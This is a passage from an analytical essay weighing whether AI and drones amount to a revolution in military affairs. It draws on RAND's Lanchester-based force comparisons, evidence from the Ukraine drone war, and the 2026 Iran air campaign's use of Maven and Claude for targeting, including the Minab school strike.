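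Daniels has since shifted his attention from whether a revolution is coming to whether AI will work under attack. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) advises the American military to presume it will fight most future operations with poor communications or none. Network-centric warfare depended on the opposite assumption. If he is right, the AI that matters most will run on the weapon, and Maven's record of processing targets at headquarters is a poor guide to how well that AI will perform.

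### AI as an enabler

In a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, Michael Horowitz, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania with a post at CNAS, called AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon such as a missile. The comparison is now common. RAND's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025) likens AI to the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

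Whether a technology is developed mainly for military or civilian customers affects who gains from it. A government can keep a stealth aircraft secret and refuse to sell it. Horowitz reasoned that if companies developed most AI for civilian customers, military uses would spread quickly and the first country to adopt them would struggle to keep its lead. Armed forces would then differ mainly in how well they reorganized to use the technology. The commercial part of this forecast has come true, as Claude's use in Maven shows. Commercial development is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster than precision strike did.

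Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe took the electricity comparison further in *Engines of Power*, which first appeared in 2021. They argued that theories of military innovation had focused on narrow technologies, such as the aircraft carrier and the nuclear weapon, and so were a poor guide to general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy. Their main case was electricity, which gave armed forces radio and the submarine's electric motor. It also changed the factories that made every other weapon, but those gains took decades to arrive. They concluded that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are broad, delayed and partly indirect, and that they favor countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology.

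If AI follows this pattern, there may never be a battle that proves its importance as the fall of France proved the value of the German armored offensive. An observer who waits for one could wrongly conclude that nothing has happened. But the theory, like Marshall's long-range forecast, is very hard to refute because it predicts broad effects after an unspecified delay.

### How fast the American military adopts AI

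A study by Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, allows a partial test. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, including technical problems, culture, industry and oversight, and uses autonomous drones as his case study.

He had seen one of the failures himself. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army experimented with putting Apaches and an aging drone called the Shadow under one command, but only as a stopgap for the scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadow was meant to provide extra surveillance for the Apache's pilots. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed, but commanders had more to gain by reporting success than by reporting problems, and the Army kept the program until 2025. The Army had the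 technology and the systems but never developed a concept that gave the drones a role of their own. The Navy of the 1930s had dealt with a similar problem by making aviation a route to high command.

The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, the program had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed the decision to run it through the military services' existing budgets and contracts.

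The evidence on industry supports Ding and Dafoe most clearly. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial drone market, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Weapons makers in the United States face limits on Chinese parts, and one manufacturer told Steckler's source that building drones there is "literally 100 times more expensive". The United States leads in advanced AI chips, but drones also need large numbers of simpler chips, a market China is on track to dominate.

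Other evidence points to faster adoption. Maven's software multiplied the military's targeting capacity within a few years. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Adoption seems to be faster when AI speeds up a job that staff already do, or when a small firm can copy a proven design, and slower when the armed forces have to change their career paths, doctrine and supply chains.

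The slow cases cannot show which of the two models is right, because the RMA model also allows for long delays. Carrier aviation took more than 20 years to develop, and in 1995 Marshall spoke of a change that would take 20 to 50 years. Many of the obstacles in the study also slow ordinary weapons. The F-35 fighter ran more than a decade late even though it has had one central program office since 2001. The dependence on civilian industry is better evidence for Ding and Dafoe, since their theory predicts it and the four elements do not include it.

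Steckler also built his study on work by Horowitz and Ding, and he chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest applications of AI. He expects a total war against a power such as China to remove most of the obstacles, though not the shortage of components or the difficulty of making many new systems work together. The delay therefore depends heavily on how threatened a country feels, and American peacetime experience may be a poor guide to an army fighting for survival.

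### RAND's four competitions

In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026), Burdette and six colleagues examine the effect that capable AI would have on four contests that make up war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. An earlier version, a 2025 working paper, was titled *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*

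According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND findings depend on the assumption that AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck in war. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the laboratory, and that drones in Ukraine still need human pilots. These limits are compatible with the RAND findings, which describe a later stage of the technology.

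### Three hundred aircraft against 950

For decades the Pentagon has preferred a small number of excellent weapons, and the Gulf War strengthened that preference. The RAND team concludes that AI shifts the advantage toward quantity. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the American XQ-58 Valkyrie.

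The report illustrates the point with 300 superior aircraft fighting 950 cheaper ones, using a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. The model assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft and that survivors always move on to a new target. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate equal to the number of enemy aircraft multiplied by the effectiveness of each one. An extra aircraft helps in two ways, by adding its own fire and by giving the enemy one more target. The strength of a force is therefore the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the *square* of their number, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

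His linear law covers fights in which aircraft pair off in separate duels, so extra aircraft have to wait their turn, and unaimed fire into an area, where a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. In both cases, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the number of units. The table gives the superior aircraft a ninefold advantage and adds a case in which the cheaper ones arrive in three separate waves.

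| Conditions | Strength of the 300 | Strength of the 950 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law, all at once | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 950² = 902,500 | The cheaper force, with about 304 left |
| Square law, three equal waves | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 3 × 317² ≈ 301,000 | The superior force, with about 238 left |
| Linear law | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 950 | The superior force, with about 194 left |

ScienceBlog describes the ninefold advantage once as killing nine enemies for every loss and once as a 9-to-1 advantage in lethality. Under the square law, the two are the same only when the sides are equal in number. With 300 aircraft against 950, the smaller side would initially destroy only about 2.8 enemies for each loss, even if its aircraft were nine times as lethal, because it faces so much more fire. If it killed nine for every loss whatever the odds, the linear law would apply and it would win.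 The RAND example therefore works only if the figure means lethality, and the team's historical case fits that reading. Germany's Me 262 jet of 1945 had roughly a 9-to-1 advantage over the American P-51 Mustang, and by the square law three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel it.

Even under the square law, the cheaper force wins only narrowly, and an advantage slightly above tenfold for the other side would reverse the result, so ScienceBlog overstates the finding when it writes that the cheaper force wins "every time". The team regards the Me 262's advantage as probably about the most that one side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. American troops far exceeded it at 73 Easting, but against an unskilled enemy. The limit is plausible for well-matched rivals, but a country whose cheap drones ran on much worse software than the enemy's could not rely on it.

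Lanchester's square law fits best when two forces meet in the open, can see each other and can use all their weapons, as might happen over the sea. Limited airfields, tankers or communications could force the larger side to attack in waves. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an Army War College publication, points out that Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire, and that concentration stops helping once more units no longer fit in the space. Fighters carry only a few missiles each, so the side that detects the other first may destroy many aircraft before they can shoot. On land, troops using Biddle's modern system hide and disperse so that most of the enemy cannot aim at them, which removes much of the advantage of numbers.

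The RAND argument depends heavily on the price estimate. At 4.7 to one, 950 robotic aircraft cost about as much as 202 crewed fighters, so the larger force is also about a third cheaper. With a quality ratio of nine to one and equal spending, the square law favors the cheap aircraft if the price ratio is above three, the square root of nine. The linear law favors them only if the price ratio is above nine, and 4.7 is well below that. The case for mass therefore depends on both low prices and the ability to attack together. Replicator's $100,000 Switchblades suggest that the United States has not yet secured those low prices.

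This finding contradicts the 1990s preference for quality, but not everything Marshall's office expected. Krepinevich had also expected smaller weapons to displace large platforms, though he did not foresee how cheap precise weapons would become. Horowitz later called the use of cheap, accurate weapons in very large numbers "precise mass."

### Hiding, command and cyber operations

The reversal is sharper on transparency. Owens had promised that linked sensors would lift the fog of war, but the RAND team expects AI to help hiders at least as much as finders, through "fog of war machines" that plan deception. Such a machine could direct swarms of decoys, send false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead and show the enemy a few real units to add to the confusion. The phrase "fog of war machines" comes from *Military Deception*, a 2019 War on the Rocks essay that Edward Geist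 and Marjory Blumenthal wrote for a government commission on AI that Work helped to lead. Geist later co-wrote the RAND report, so the report develops his earlier idea and does not confirm it independently.

The team also gives a mathematical reason. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and approximate methods often do well on ordinary ones. A hider would have to create hard cases deliberately. The stronger argument is that no computer can analyze information its sensors never collected. American commanders met that limit in Operation Anaconda, where faster analysis would not have revealed fighters whom no sensor had detected.

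Soldiers have already fooled AI with much simpler methods. Steckler recalls that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Finders will improve too, so such tricks don't show who will win in the long run. Still, Krepinevich's warning about decoys and tunnels looks more accurate than Owens's promise. According to another War on the Rocks essay, AI will thicken the fog of war, partly because it will speed up decisions and make deception better and more common.

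The RAND team expects less change in command. It thinks that mission command, the existing practice in which senior officers set the goal and local commanders choose how to reach it, will survive rather than give way to a single all-seeing headquarters or to swarms that decide everything for themselves. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, and AI can make both cleverer without removing that difference. Cebrowski and Garstka also wanted units to act without waiting for orders, but they relied on everyone sharing the same picture of the battle, whereas the RAND team argues for local initiative because people often won't share one.

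In cyber operations, attackers now have the advantage because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. The team thinks AI could narrow this gap by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. Defenders would gain more than attackers, but only if they replaced their old code, and armed forces keep equipment for decades. AI security tools would also become targets, and an attacker who took control of one could gain access to the whole network it was guarding.

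## Ukraine and Iran as evidence for and against a new revolution, 2022–2026

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have given analysts combat evidence to test these forecasts. Ukraine provides most of the evidence on drones, and the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, provides most of the evidence on AI. The two technologies need separate treatment because drones with human pilots could change war a great deal even if AI changed it little. A country can also lose a war despite using technology that transforms how wars are fought, as Germany did after tanks and aircraft transformed land warfare in 1940.

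### Biddle's comparison with the world wars

In August 2023 Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the war in Ukraine resembled earlier wars much more than one would expect from its drones and satellites. He summarized the evidence in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). In a year and a half, Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with. Few people had concluded from heavy losses in earlier wars that the tank was obsolete. Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Germany lost 113 percent of its opening stock in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, because its factories kept replacing the tanks it lost.

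Biddle also examined the claim that drones had made artillery far deadlier by finding its targets. He assumed that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and used the Ukrainian defense ministry's count of total Russian casualties. That gave about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as part of a slow, almost linear rise. If the ministry exaggerated Russian losses, the true rate was lower, which would strengthen his argument.

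The tank comparison is less convincing. Armies that hide their tanks from drones lose fewer of them, so a moderate loss rate can mean either that tanks survive well or that they no longer fill their usual combat role.

Biddle's explanation was adaptation. Russian jamming greatly reduced the accuracy of the satellite-guided rockets the United States sent in 2022, and soldiers on both sides spread out, dug in and hid, as the modern system prescribes. Territorial gains also varied far more than the technology did. Ukraine retook about 6,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in less than two weeks in September 2022, but only a few hundred in its summer offensive of 2023. *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, a later essay by Biddle, attributes such differences to the defenders. Attackers break through when positions are shallow, badly prepared or poorly supplied, or when the troops in them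 don't want to fight, and this was true of Russian forces around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022. By late spring 2023 the Russians had built deep defenses of a kind that has stopped most attackers for more than a century.

This explains the first two years of the war well. But Biddle measured lethality by casualties per artillery shell, and artillery has since stopped being the main killer.

### Pettyjohn's study and what has changed since

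Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at CNAS, reached a conclusion similar to Biddle's. Her CNAS study of the war up to August 2023, *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), draws on published research, news reports, social media footage and confidential interviews with American and NATO officials and outside experts, but she did no fieldwork in Ukraine. Almost all the videos show successful strikes, so she relied on them only to establish which drones had been used, not how often they succeeded.

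Her test for a revolution was truly disruptive change. Drones had made armed forces significantly more effective, which fell short of that test, but she thought they might meet it if they became more autonomous, connected more broadly with other weapons, and reshaped doctrine and organization.

| Pettyjohn's finding in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Humans pilot most drones | Still true, but many Ukrainian drones can fly the last few hundred meters alone if jamming cuts the link |
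| Drones are not broadly networked | Ukraine combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers in one shared picture |
| Small drones have local effects | Ukraine also strikes supply depots and headquarters 30 to 300 km behind the front |
| Each side quickly copies the other | Still true |
| Massed artillery dominates | Drones cause most casualties |

The last change is the largest. Paul Scharre (2026), a colleague of Pettyjohn's at CNAS, reports that drones have replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties. The military analyst Rob Lee, in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, considers 80 percent a decent estimate of the share of casualties caused by drones on both sides, though nobody can know the exact number. Pettyjohn had judged that even large numbers of small drones could not match the power of artillery fire. A drone still carries a smaller charge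 than a shell, but this mattered less than she expected once soldiers were moving in ones and twos.

Ukraine has met Pettyjohn's organizational condition. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, the country has a separate Unmanned Systems Force and drone operations at every level of its army. It had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026. The evidence on networking is also fairly strong, but Ukraine's main system, Delta, was already in wide use when Pettyjohn wrote, so some of the difference from her assessment is a matter of judgment.

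The condition of autonomy remains largely unmet. In June 2026 Small Wars Journal carried a report of fully autonomous drones killing Russian soldiers, but human pilots still do most of the flying.

Pettyjohn's point about copying explains why drones gave neither army a decisive advantage, but it is a weak argument against a revolution. The American and Japanese navies both had strong carrier fleets in 1941, and the carrier still transformed naval war.

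### Zagorodnyuk's case for a revolution

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister in 2019–20, thinks the criteria for a revolution in military affairs are now met. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk 2026) lists the usual elements of technology, concepts and organization, and adds the requirement that established doctrines become unreliable. He allows that historians will decide later whether to call it a revolution.

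His main evidence is what Horowitz called precise mass. In the revolution of the 1990s, Western forces substituted accuracy for numbers, so they bought fewer and more expensive weapons. Ukraine now has both. It reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small and steered by a pilot over a video link. Russia has sent almost 1,000 long-range attack drones against Ukraine in a single night. Zagorodnyuk writes that Ukrainian drone units make up 20 percent of personnel and inflict more than 80 percent of enemy casualties.

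Taken literally, those shares mean that a member of a drone unit inflicts, on average, about 16 times as many casualties as someone in the rest of the force. That would exceed the tenfold gain Krepinevich looked for, but the comparison is misleading. The other 80 percent includes cooks, mechanics and medics, as well as the infantry whose positions force the Russians to expose themselves by advancing. Krepinevich was also comparing whole armed forces over time, whereas these shares compare parts of a single force.

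Zagorodnyuk's argument about doctrine is stronger. Western armies expect to gain control of the air and then move freely on the ground. In Ukraine, an air force could drive off enemy aircraft and still leave its troops exposed to thousands of drones flying at treetop height. Soldiers who gather for an attack usually take losses before they meet enemy ground troops, so the Russians have largely given up big formations and advance in groups of a few men. He thinks that earlier revolutions mostly helped the attacker and that this one, at least for now, helps the defender.

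He also describes a change in how armies obtain weapons. Many Ukrainian brigades repair and modify their own drones, stock parts and report problems directly to manufacturers, who may change a design within weeks or days. This is the kind of organizational change Marshall asked for, and Daniels did not find it in the United States or China.

As a former minister, Zagorodnyuk has an interest in persuading NATO of the value of Ukraine's experience, but Lee's casualty estimate agrees with his. It is harder to judge how new this way of fighting is. Drones that hit reserves and supply lines far behind the front do what DARPA intended Assault Breaker to do in 1978, and Delta is a working version of network-centric warfare. Zagorodnyuk accepts that the new weapons grew out of the revolution of the 1990s, but claims that their low price has changed that revolution's logic.

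### Stalemate, weak maneuver and missing airpower

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British defense institute RUSI, has made the fullest reply to this enthusiasm. In *America's Drone Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs, he accepts that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat, but attributes their dominance to unusual conditions. Neither side controls the air. Both lost many of their best armored units early in the war and have been unable to carry out large-scale combined-arms maneuver since mid-2023. Shells and launchers have run short. Cheap drones do well against small groups of infantry crossing minefields toward fixed positions.

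Bronk also questions whether drones decide who holds ground. Russian aircraft release hundreds of glide bombs a week from more than 40 miles behind the front. The bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kg and can destroy deep shelters that small drones barely damage. Drones cause most daily losses, but he considers the bombs the greater threat to fortified towns such as Chasiv Yar.

Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, cite the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. On this view, drones look all-powerful because armies have forgotten how to attack. Lee's estimate of 80 percent needs a similar qualification. He attributes it partly to Russian infiltration tactics, since it makes little sense to fire artillery at one man.

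But the Russians adopted those tactics largely because drones inflicted heavy losses on anything larger. Drones make maneuver harder and are also more effective against forces that maneuver poorly, but the order of events helps to separate the two effects. Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed against mines and deep defenses while artillery was still the main cause of casualties, so drones did not create the stalemate, though they have since made it much harder to end.

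Events in 2026 give Biddle some support. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* thinks Ukraine's recent improvement comes more from combining drones with infantry and artillery than from better use of drones alone. An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests that layered air defenses and better-protected vehicles might one day let armored formations move again. Ukrainian ground robots, which cost about $24,000 each, already carry out thousands of missions a month and increasingly help take and hold ground.

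Layton Mandle (2026), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, goes further than Bronk and denies that drones have affected strategic outcomes. He reports that small piloted drones destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, usually after mines or missiles have immobilized them. Some of his evidence is old. His essay appeared in August 2026 but describes peace talks in 2025 as still to come. He treats Ukraine's independent drone teams as a temporary measure because Ukraine and Russia have since brought such units under central control, but creating a permanent drone force seems better evidence for organizational change than against it. Ukraine also used drone boats and antiship missiles to sink 13 Russian ships in the first two years of the war, which is hard to dismiss as a merely tactical success.

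History justifies some of the skepticism. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, Biddle in 2004 listed six inventions that had led people to announce a revolution too early, including dynamite, the machine gun and the naval torpedo.

Much of the disagreement is about scope. Hundley's definition requires a change in only *some part* of warfare, and close combat on land may already qualify, provided that massed armored attack does not become viable again. Bronk's main concern is a war between the United States and China fought across thousands of miles of ocean. Most small attack drones could not reach the fight, and the more capable uncrewed aircraft would cost up to $30 million each. A revolution in land combat might therefore have little effect on the war the Pentagon worries about most.

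None of this establishes a revolution in AI. Zagorodnyuk cautions that the intelligence behind drone warfare is still mostly human. On the Russian side, Pukhov and Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, take a similar position in *The Digital War Is the New Reality*. They accept that a "drone revolution" has happened but expect AI to remain secondary for a long time.

### AI and the pace of strikes on Iran

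AI had a much larger role in the American air campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the military used Maven, a system that combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It then identified the unit best placed to attack each target and proposed a route and weapons. Adding Claude let officers ask for lists of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system reviewed damage reports and produced a new list within minutes. Krepinevich had named slow damage assessment as one of the gaps in the American forces of 1992.

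Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called the process "revolutionary". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had reduced tasks that took hours or days to seconds. Chatham House (2026) reports that he also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other AI companies to replace it.

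American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, gives 5,500 strikes for the first 11 days, and the White House counted more than 13,000 targets after 38 days. The average was 500 a day for the first 11 days and about 280 a day afterwards. Both figures are far below the 5,000 targets a day that Maven with Claude could reportedly process, so analysis probably no longer limited the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets are more likely limits.

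Other analysts broadly agree with Steckler that AI added speed and scale but not a new way of fighting. Steven Feldstein said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* that scale was the new feature of the war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that the underlying principles were not new to the American or Israeli military.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Klare says it killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school, and that the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times in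 March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human mistakes.

The two accounts are compatible, because people had failed to update the record and a system that compiles targets from outdated records will include mistaken ones. Older methods can fail in the same way, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after planners used faulty maps. The public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the school or a person had already listed it, or how long anyone spent checking. Klare therefore treats AI's part in the strike as unclear.

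John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts more of the blame on haste. He calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each, which assumes that officers considered them one at a time, around the clock. In practice many teams work in parallel, and planners had presumably studied many of the opening targets before the war, so the figure does not measure how long anyone took. His concern about speed is still reasonable. Another RUSI commentary agrees that AI gave American forces a real advantage in tempo, but argues that it reduced human deliberation almost to nothing.

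### Faster targeting without strategic success

Arquilla argues more broadly that strategic air power failed in Iran, as it had before, even with AI. The Iranian government survived, and Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco explain that the United States won what they call a war of destruction, fought high above Iran, but lost a war of disruption, fought at low altitude around the strait. Iran needed only enough cheap drones and missiles to make the passage too dangerous for shipping. The threat pushed American carriers and fighters too far back to guard the 21-mile-wide strait, though they could still bomb Iran.

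The best argument for the other side begins with the damage the bombing did. American officials say that rapid retargeting let the United States disable Iranian forces and keep them from recovering. Bremer and Grieco themselves accept that the campaign gave the United States control of the air over much of Iran, sank much of Iran's traditional navy and damaged its missile and drone forces. According to an assessment summarized by Small Wars Journal (2026), further strikes could still constrain Iran and create bargaining power, but their value would diminish unless Washington had a credible political plan. On this view, AI performed the task the Pentagon gave it, and the failure came from choosing the wrong task.

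That seems right as far as AI is concerned. A better targeting system can't reopen a strait if nobody has planned to defend the ships in it. But the claim about recovery goes too far, since Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during the 39 days of fighting. The war is also weak evidence of what AI would do for an army with sounder aims, because there is no similar campaign without AI to compare it with.

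### Scharre on a revolution without a lasting lead

In *Losing the War of the Future* (June 2026), Scharre argues that drones and AI are transforming war, and that neither will give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

His evidence on drones is mostly about production and cost. The US Army is buying about 50,000 drones, a tiny fraction of Ukraine's annual output. During the war with Iran, American forces sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot missile at a drone worth $35,000 or less, and they used up roughly half their Patriots. This disadvantage need not be permanent. The new Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, while estimates of the drone's price range from $7,000 to $35,000.

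Iran did its most expensive damage with missiles, which destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft and struck five refueling planes. These strikes show that the older precision-strike revolution has reached a medium-sized power, and are weaker evidence for a new revolution based on drones.

Scharre argues that Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train theirs on the output of American models. Armed forces take much longer than that to absorb new technology. Like Horowitz, he therefore expects the advantage to go to whichever military makes better use of tools that everyone can get. He supports this with Biddle's finding that the technology gap between opponents averaged less than three years. If opponents usually have roughly equal technology, their methods must explain most of the difference in results.

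Biddle used the same finding to argue against a revolution, and Scharre uses it to predict who will benefit from one. The two uses are compatible, since a technology can change war for everyone at once. But a three-year lead could matter much more in AI than in tanks, if an army managed to use it. A tank three years newer than its opponent is often only slightly better, whereas three years separate the first version of ChatGPT from models that can carry out long software projects.

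Scharre's own recommendations allow for this. He wants tighter controls on chip exports because running AI at scale takes a lot of computing power, even when both sides have equally good models. He hopes the controls could stretch a three-month lead to perhaps 18 months, and that the Pentagon would use the time to experiment and develop new doctrine. He also gives a reason to doubt that it would use the time well. In 1943, three years after the fall of France, the general in charge of the US Army's ground forces was still arguing that the German armored offensive had been an aberration and that tanks should support the infantry.
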